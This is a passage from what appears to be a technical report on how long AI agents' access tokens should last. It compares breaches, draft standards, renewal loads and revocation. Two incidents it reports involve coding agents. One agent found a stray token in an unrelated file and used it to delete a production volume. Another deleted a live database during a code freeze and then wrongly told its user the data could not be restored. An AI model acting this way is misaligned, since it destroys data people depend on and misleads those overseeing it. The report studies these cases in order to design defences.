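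Closing the servers stopped Context.ai's agents from using the tokens, but it didn't cancel the thief's copies. The Vercel employee's token gave access to a Google account, so it worked until it expired or somebody revoked it with Google. Nobody at Context.ai knew it needed revoking. If the thief had only an access token that lasted an hour, it would have stopped working within an hour of the shutdown, even if nobody revoked it.

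Whether that would have protected Vercel depends on when the thief first used the token, and on whether the thief also had a refresh token and the means to use it. Neither company gives these facts, though Trend Micro puts the first use in March. If the first use came weeks after the theft, a one-hour access token without renewal would have been useless by then, but if it came within minutes, the thief could have got in with a one-hour token and perhaps even a five-minute one.

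The token was also only the first step. Vercel (2026) says the attacker used the access to take over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached Vercel's internal systems, but it doesn't explain how each step worked. Once the attacker controlled the employee's account, the expiry of the original token no longer mattered. A five-minute limit might have interrupted the takeover, but reading a login code in someone's mailbox takes only seconds. Narrower permissions might have prevented it, since a token that can only edit one folder of documents is of little use for taking over an account.

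Inside Vercel, the attacker read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. These can include database passwords and keys for other services. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, so one break-in can expose credentials for many unrelated systems.

At least one of the keys may have leaked nine days or more before Vercel announced the breach on 19 April. A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that, he said, had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this is one customer's report and doesn't prove that Vercel already knew. If the key had been valid for only an hour, a copy made on 10 April would have expired well before the announcement. But a website needs working credentials all day, so if it had stored each replacement in the same place, the thief could have copied that too.

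Vercel also warns customers that deleting a project does not disable the keys stored in it. The services that issued those keys will still accept them until the customer replaces them.

The dates in this case are less certain than those in Cloudflare's log. Trend Micro originally dated the first compromise to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months of access, but later corrected its estimate of the access period to about two months.

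### A token found in a file

PocketOS lost its database on 24 April 2026. Crane, its founder, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the company's system when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The agent looked for a token that would allow this, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

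Crane had created the token to manage website names and did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token was long-lived and gave access to the whole account.

A short lifetime would have been more likely to prevent this incident than the other three. Crane created the token for an earlier job, though he doesn't say when. If it had lasted five minutes or an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. The agent might then have stopped or kept looking. If the computer also held a login that could create new tokens, the agent could have made another one.

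Narrower permissions would have been a more reliable fix, because a token that could only manage domain names couldn't have deleted the database, however old it was. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the permission levels he describes limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Such a limit might have protected the live data if it had confined the token to the test environment, but perhaps not if the token had still covered the whole project.

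Railway's main response was to make deletion reversible. Users already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Now both have the 48-hour delay. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, so this delay would have given him plenty of time to undo the deletion, even if the agent's token had been issued seconds earlier.

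Railway eventually recovered all the data, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

Railway also offers an MCP server that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk, so there would have been no forgotten file holding a token. An agent can still misuse a tool that its user has approved, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that, because the server offers only predefined tools, it's "not possible for an agent to go rogue".

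### A permission the agent already had

Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025), and it didn't have to search for a credential to do so. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July 2025.

Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze. According to his account on SaaStr, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit used the same database for development and live data, so the access the agent needed for its ordinary work also allowed it to delete the live records.

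A five-minute or one-hour token would not have prevented the deletion, because whichever token was current would have permitted it. Lemkin had been working with the agent for more than 100 hours, and with five-minute tokens the runtime would have renewed its access about 1,200 times.

It isn't certain how long the deletion took. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". This is weak evidence, because the project was only about nine days old and the agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, which he later restored.

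A short token lifetime could have helped if the issuer had stopped granting tokens that could change the live database at the start of the freeze. Once its current token expired, the agent would have been unable to change that database, even if it ignored the written instruction to freeze. SaaStr says Replit's design at the time made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

Replit instead separated the development and production databases. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. The agent can still affect it indirectly. If the agent deletes a table or otherwise changes the structure of the development database, publishing the app makes the same change to the production database, so the user's decision to publish is the last check.

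### From first use to finished theft

Cloudflare's log shows that the final visit took 3 minutes and 55 seconds from login to completed export. The table shows, for common token lifetimes, the chance that a stolen access token would last long enough for the same export if the thief copied it at a random point in its life, used it immediately and couldn't renew it.

| Token lifetime | Chance of enough time for the export |
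|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 74% |
| 1 hour | 93% |

Five-minute tokens would therefore stop most thefts of this kind, but one-hour tokens would stop few. A thief who knew about the limit could take less data to finish before the token expired. On 13 August, the thief took nine seconds to log in and send a query that returned customer records, and a five-minute token would have at least that much time left 97% of the time.

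A shorter lifetime helps more if the thief waits before using the token. The log begins when the thief reached Cloudflare, so it doesn't show when the thief copied Cloudflare's token. If the thief took all the Drift tokens together, before the first attacks on 8 August, Cloudflare's token went unused for at least four days. A one-day lifetime without renewal would have made it useless by then. A thief who steals hundreds of tokens may take days to use them all, so expiry best protects the victims attacked last.

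These timings come from one thief who was careful to avoid attention, so they don't establish a general rate. A more direct test would be to plant credentials in public code and on web pages and record when somebody first tries each one. The delay could vary greatly by location, because automated scanners can read new public code continuously, while a token in a private support case is safe until someone steals the case.

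### Failed attempts and expired tokens

These four incidents can't show how often short lifetimes work. If a thief tries an expired token and the service refuses it, no data is lost and the company has nothing to announce. So in most published incidents, the credential still worked.

Cloudflare's log includes one failed attempt. On 9 August, three days before the first successful login, the same intruder tested a customer's Cloudflare API token and got an error because the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't say whether the token had expired or been revoked, or where it came from. Cloudflare probably wouldn't have published this attempt, or perhaps even noticed it, if the intruder hadn't later succeeded by another route.

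Services could reduce this bias by counting the expired tokens they refuse. The total would overstate theft, because legitimate programs also send expired tokens when they renew late. Expired tokens from unfamiliar addresses would be a better sign of theft, particularly if the same address tried tokens belonging to several customers.

None of the four incidents shows a gateway or service overriding a token's lifetime by accepting it from an agent after it expired. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the agents used access that was still valid, and nothing in the accounts of the two thefts suggests that the tokens had expired. This is only weak evidence that gateways enforce expiry correctly, because an investigator would have to compare the token's expiry with the time of the last accepted call to detect an override, and none of the companies published both. A gateway's log may also record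 that it allowed a call but not that the decision came from a cache. To find such a fault after an incident, an operator would need the gateway to log the token's expiry with every call it accepted.

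## Proposed lifetimes for agent credentials and what they cost

Guidance for AI agents widely recommends short-lived credentials but seldom requires them. The documents that apply most broadly don't define "short". Specific figures come mainly from articles, research proposals and early drafts, and five minutes is common.

### Requirements and recommendations

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (version of 28 July 2026) recommends short-lived access tokens ("SHOULD") but doesn't require them ("MUST") or specify a lifetime. It does require an MCP server to accept only tokens issued for that server, and not to forward them to the services behind it. If a program can't keep a secret, for instance because it runs on a user's laptop, the issuer must replace its refresh token at every renewal. If a thief copies such a token, the thief and the program will both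 try to use it, and the second attempt alerts the issuer.

These rules don't cover every agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that communicate with the agent locally should instead take credentials from their environment, which may well be permanent keys.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires every agent credential to have an expiry but only recommends that it be short-lived. It calls static API keys an "antipattern" and forbids giving the language model access to credentials. Its design can use SPIFFE, an established system that gives programs identities. SPIFFE can check where a program is running before issuing a short-lived credential, and it supplies a new key with each one. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, which gives it more standing than an individual's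 proposal, but it isn't yet a standard.

Two individual drafts set firmer outer limits. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) requires that a token passed to a second agent expire no later than the token it came from. *AAuth-Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) recommends a maximum of 24 hours for the token that proves an agent's identity. The token's provider decides at each renewal whether to keep trusting the agent, and can revoke the token between renewals. The 24-hour limit isn't directly comparable with five minutes for a payment permission, because the agent may need further tokens before a service lets it do anything.

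*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three protocols that agents use to communicate. The Agent Communication Protocol recommended short-lived tokens but left enforcement optional. Google's A2A did not enforce expiry, and some of its tokens lasted for hours. CORAL's tokens lasted 24 hours by default. The comparison drew on code, threat modelling and published research, but its assessment of A2A came from the literature alone. It therefore describes what the protocols allowed in 2025 more than how companies used them.

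### Where the five-minute figure comes from

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes a default credential lifetime of five minutes. When a task starts, a server called a broker gives the agent a new identity and a token that covers only that task. If the task runs long, the agent can renew a limited number of times, but cannot gain permissions by renewing. Artis doesn't say what the limit should be. He writes that NIST, the American standards agency, has recognised traditional access management as inadequate for agents, but he doesn't cite a NIST figure to support the five-minute default.

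Artis illustrates the exposure from longer tokens with 100 agents that finish their tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens, repeated 1,000 times a day. Each day's tokens remain valid for a combined 21,666 hours after their tasks are done. The arithmetic is right, but the scenario isn't quite possible, since only 720 two-minute rounds fit into a day one after another. The total also measures how long tokens are open to theft, not how often they are stolen. A five-minute token would outlast each task by three minutes instead of 13, which would remove about three quarters of the excess. Removing the rest requires ending each token when its task ends.

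Subramanian and Sengupta mention five minutes too, but they generally prefer an online check.

The most detailed schedule comes from the IETF draft *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), which sets lifetimes according to what the agent can do:

| What the token permits | Recommended (minutes) | Upper limit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | 60 | 120 |
| Reading internal data | 30 | 60 |
| Making low-risk changes | 15 | 30 |
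| Making high-risk changes | 5 | 15 |
| Running programs or deleting | 5 | 10 |

The draft recommends halving these lifetimes for bearer tokens. The invoicing agent's payments would probably count as high risk, so its bearer token should last two and a half minutes. The draft includes no data to support the schedule and has since expired.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, suggests credential lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for an assistant with a user present and 15 to 60 minutes for background jobs. For tasks that last many hours, it suggests dividing the work into stages with separate credentials, some of which might last one to six hours. It presents these figures as general good practice, without measurements.

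### Lifetimes in use

The available evidence suggests that actual deployments are well behind these proposals. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of open-source MCP servers in which more than half relied on static keys or personal access tokens. A contributor to MCP's text on refresh tokens, writing for the software company Arcade, gives 15 minutes as an example of an access token's lifetime, but this is not a survey result. Issuers could supply better evidence by publishing the range of lifetimes they grant to agents and how often each token is renewed.

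Many agents don't have their own credential. The IETF draft *WAG* (2026) describes platforms where customers create an agent for each channel or project, but the person who creates the agent usually can't issue credentials for it, so in practice all the agents in one installation share a single credential. Shortening its lifetime would do little to help an operator stop one hijacked agent, because the issuer can't refuse that agent's renewal without also cutting off the others.

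### Binding a token to a key

A key-bound token works only for a program that can prove it holds a particular private key. One common method, called DPoP, works as follows:

1. The runtime creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and proves to the issuer that it holds the private one.
2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token.
3. For each call, the runtime signs a short proof with the private key and sends it with the token.
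4. The service checks that the proof is recent and that its signature matches the fingerprint. If not, it refuses the call.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the proof. If they also copy a proof, they might be able to reuse it briefly, so the AAP draft recommends that proofs last at most 60 seconds. The other common method ties the token to the certificate that the runtime uses to open its connection.

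Key binding weakens one of the main arguments for five-minute tokens. If the invoicing agent's token leaks without its key, the thief can't use it, however long it has left. The AAP draft allows a key-bound token only twice the lifetime of a bearer token, which seems cautious for this kind of theft. But many thieves take more than a token. In the Drift attack, the thief also copied secrets from the program's settings, and would probably have copied a private key stored there. Secure hardware can stop a key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use the hardware to sign requests.

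Key binding gives no protection against a hijacked or misaligned agent, because the runtime holds the right key and signs whatever calls the model generates.

### Narrow permissions, renewal caps and fresh checks

**Permissions for one task.** Each token in the AAP draft specifies a task, its purpose, the permitted actions, and limits such as the number of requests per hour. This reduces the harm in all three threat cases, because neither a thief nor the agent can do more than the token allows. It doesn't prevent misuse within the task, so an agent with a token for paying invoices can still pay a fraudulent one. The draft requires services to reject calls that clearly fall outside the purpose, but lets each service decide whether and how to judge if a particular action fits.

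Artis's broker limits which permissions an application may request, but an orchestrator, the program that starts the other agents, chooses the permissions for each task. An attacker who hijacks the orchestrator can therefore request any permissions within that limit.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions again when a request passes through several programs inside a service. The service can exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to one payment and its amount. A thief who finds the transaction token in a log can't use it to raise the amount or start another payment.

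If an issuer caps renewals at *r* for a token with lifetime *L*, the agent keeps its access for at most (*r* + 1) × *L*. With five-minute tokens and 11 renewals, that is an hour. If someone hijacks the agent at the start of that hour and the operator takes six hours to notice, the cap ends access five hours before the operator could have ended it by refusing renewal.

The invoicing agent works all day, so its operator would have to divide the work into batches and have a separate scheduler start each one. A new run would not contain the attacker's hidden text unless it read the same invoice again. The cap helps less against a misaligned agent, which might resume its behaviour in the next batch unless somebody reviews the work between batches. The cap also fails if the agent can start new runs itself.

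Surapani and colleagues want an authorization decision at each call. An operator who finds this too slow could turn off the gateway's cache only for actions that are hard to undo, such as a first payment to a new bank account. Looking up the token again before such an action catches a revocation, but a person or an independent rule has to examine the payment to catch a hijacking that nobody has noticed.

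Kasselman and colleagues require the user's confirmation to go to the issuer, which can send a request to the user's phone and then grant the access. They don't accept a click in the agent's own window as permission. They acknowledge that CIBA, the existing standard for such requests, doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

| Measure | Stolen access token | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent |
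|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Ends the theft if the thief can't renew | Helps once the issuer refuses renewal | Helps once the issuer refuses renewal |
| Key binding | Makes a copy useless without the key | No effect | No effect |
| Permissions for one task | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Cap on renewals | Matters only if the thief can renew | Ends access even if unnoticed | Ends access, but behaviour may return |
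| Fresh check with approval | May stop the action | May catch an unfamiliar payee | May miss payments that look normal |

A limit on the number of calls can be added to any of these.

### Renewals for 10,000 agents

If a company has *N* agents with one token each, its issuer handles *N*/*L* renewals a second, where *L* is in seconds. For 10,000 agents:

| Token lifetime | Renewals a second | Renewals a day |
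|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33 | 2,880,000 |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 960,000 |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 240,000 |
| 24 hours | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The actual figures would be higher. The AAP draft advises programs to stop using a stored token after 80% of its remaining lifetime, which raises 33 renewals a second to about 42. MCP requires a separate token for each server, so if every agent used six servers, 33 renewals a second would become 200. If each token covered a single task, and each agent started a new two-minute task as soon as it finished the last, the issuer would grant 83 tokens a second for one server, however long each token could last.

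These loads are manageable for a well-built issuer. Let's Encrypt's retired OCSP service received about 130,000 queries a second, although it could prepare its answers in advance, while a token issuer has to create each token separately. Sudden peaks are harder to handle than the average load. If the company restarts all its agents at 09:00, their five-minute tokens all expire at 09:05, and the issuer receives 10,000 requests at once. The runtimes can avoid this by renewing at slightly randomized times.

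Longer-lived tokens don't necessarily save requests if the gateway has to look them up. With 10,000 busy agents, a single gateway that stores each answer for five minutes makes about 33 lookups a second, the same rate as renewing five-minute tokens. If it checks every ten seconds, it makes 1,000. An operator who wants revocation to take effect within a few seconds without that traffic has to rely on revocation notices.

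### Outages and interrupted tasks

The larger drawback of short lifetimes is that agents need a working issuer more often. Suppose each runtime renews its token after 80% of the token's lifetime, and the issuer then fails for ten minutes. Five-minute tokens would have between one and five minutes left when the failure begins, so all 10,000 agents would stop within five minutes. One-hour tokens would have at least 12 minutes left, so no agent would stop.

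Kasselman and colleagues write that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry. Automatic renewal prevents outages caused by someone forgetting to replace a credential, but it makes an issuer failure more disruptive. A company with five-minute tokens therefore needs a backup issuer that can take over within about a minute.

A failed renewal may also stop an agent halfway through a task, which GitGuardian warns can leave partial writes and repeated actions. If the invoicing agent loses access after paying 120 of 200 invoices and restarts from the beginning, it could pay the first 120 twice. The payments service can prevent this by giving each payment a permanent identifier and refusing duplicates. The runtime can also check before each step that the token will remain valid until the step finishes.

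Refresh tokens can also cause failures. Suppose the issuer cancels the old refresh token and sends a new one, but the network drops the reply. The runtime still has only the old token, and if it uses that token again, the issuer may treat the reuse as theft. If one reply in 100,000 were lost, 10,000 agents would have this problem about 29 times a day in total with five-minute access tokens, and two or three times a day with one-hour tokens.

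In Kumar's solution, the runtime attaches a secret recovery key to its request and repeats the key when it retries. The issuer then sends the same new tokens again, if nobody has used the new refresh token. Kumar recommends allowing this for at most 300 seconds. The access token's lifetime doesn't restart, so a runtime that recovers a five-minute token after four minutes has one minute left. The invoicing agent avoids the problem because it has no refresh token and can just ask for another access token.

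An agent that acts for an absent user may be unable to renew its token. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), programs must not assume they will receive a refresh token, because the issuer decides whether to provide one. Without one, a three-hour task with five-minute tokens could require the user to return 35 times. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the July 2026 version of MCP clarified how programs request refresh tokens because agents' tasks can run for a long time. A refresh token keeps the task going but gives thieves a longer-lived credential to steal.

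### Clocks, caches and spare keys

If a service's clock is five minutes fast, a five-minute token looks expired when it arrives. The AAP draft therefore lets services accept tokens for up to five minutes after expiry. This adds 8% to the lifetime of a one-hour token, but it doubles that of a five-minute token and triples the two and a half minutes recommended for a high-risk bearer token. Operators who want very short lifetimes need accurate clocks and a much smaller tolerance, perhaps 30 seconds.

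When checks become slow or take a lot of computing power, engineers are tempted to store the results, for the same reason that DNS operators set minimum TTLs. The AAP draft suggests storing the result of checking a token until the token expires. It also calls for every service to enforce a revocation within 60 seconds. A service can do both only if it deletes the stored result when it receives a revocation notice. Kasselman and colleagues require a service that has received a notice to stop using any decision the notice has made invalid.

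GitGuardian says some teams respond to unreliable renewals by keeping a long-lived credential in reserve. This spare credential can undo most of the benefit of short-lived tokens. If the runtime switches to it automatically, an attacker who can disrupt the issuer can move the agent onto a credential that doesn't expire. If it is in a file the agent can read, the agent might find and use it, as PocketOS's agent did with a forgotten token. GitGuardian advises giving each exception an owner, narrow permissions and regular reviews. For the invoicing agent, the operator could also limit the spare credential to reading invoices, store it where the runtime can't reach it and require a person to enable it.

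### Longer tokens with fast revocation

A company could issue one-hour tokens instead of five-minute ones and notify services when it revokes a token. The AAP draft allows the issuer 30 seconds to distribute a revocation and each service another 30 seconds to apply it. Artis calls for less than 30 seconds in total. Neither reports measured delays.

If the notices arrive, the longer tokens can require fewer messages and be faster to withdraw. Suppose the company has 10,000 agents and eight gateways, and revokes 100 agents' tokens a day. Using one-hour tokens instead of five-minute ones avoids 2.64 million renewals a day and adds only 800 notices. When the operator catches an agent misbehaving, the agent loses access within a minute, while with five-minute tokens and no revocation it might keep access for another five minutes.

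Five-minute tokens are better when a revocation notice goes missing or nobody knows there is anything to revoke. With one-hour tokens, a gateway that misses a notice might accept a revoked token for an hour instead of five minutes. Liu and colleagues found that the issuer's records may still show the notice as delivered. A thief can also use an unbound token for up to an hour if nobody notices the theft. Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation but also require services to act on revocation notices, which suggests that they don't expect expiry to be enough on its own.

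The better option depends mostly on what the token permits. For reading invoices, a one-hour key-bound token with revocation notices seems reasonable, since a leaked copy is useless without the key and a ten-minute outage doesn't stop any agents. For payments, the extra renewals are a small burden compared with one fraudulent transfer, and it may be better for the agent to stop during an outage than to keep paying on a permission that nobody can withdraw. The invoicing agent could hold both tokens and keep reading invoices during an outage while payments wait.

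An operator who starts with one-hour payment tokens can shorten them in steps, recording failed renewals and interrupted payments at each step. If failures rise sharply at five minutes, the operator should make renewal more reliable before shortening the lifetime further, because those failures lead teams to add a permanent spare key.
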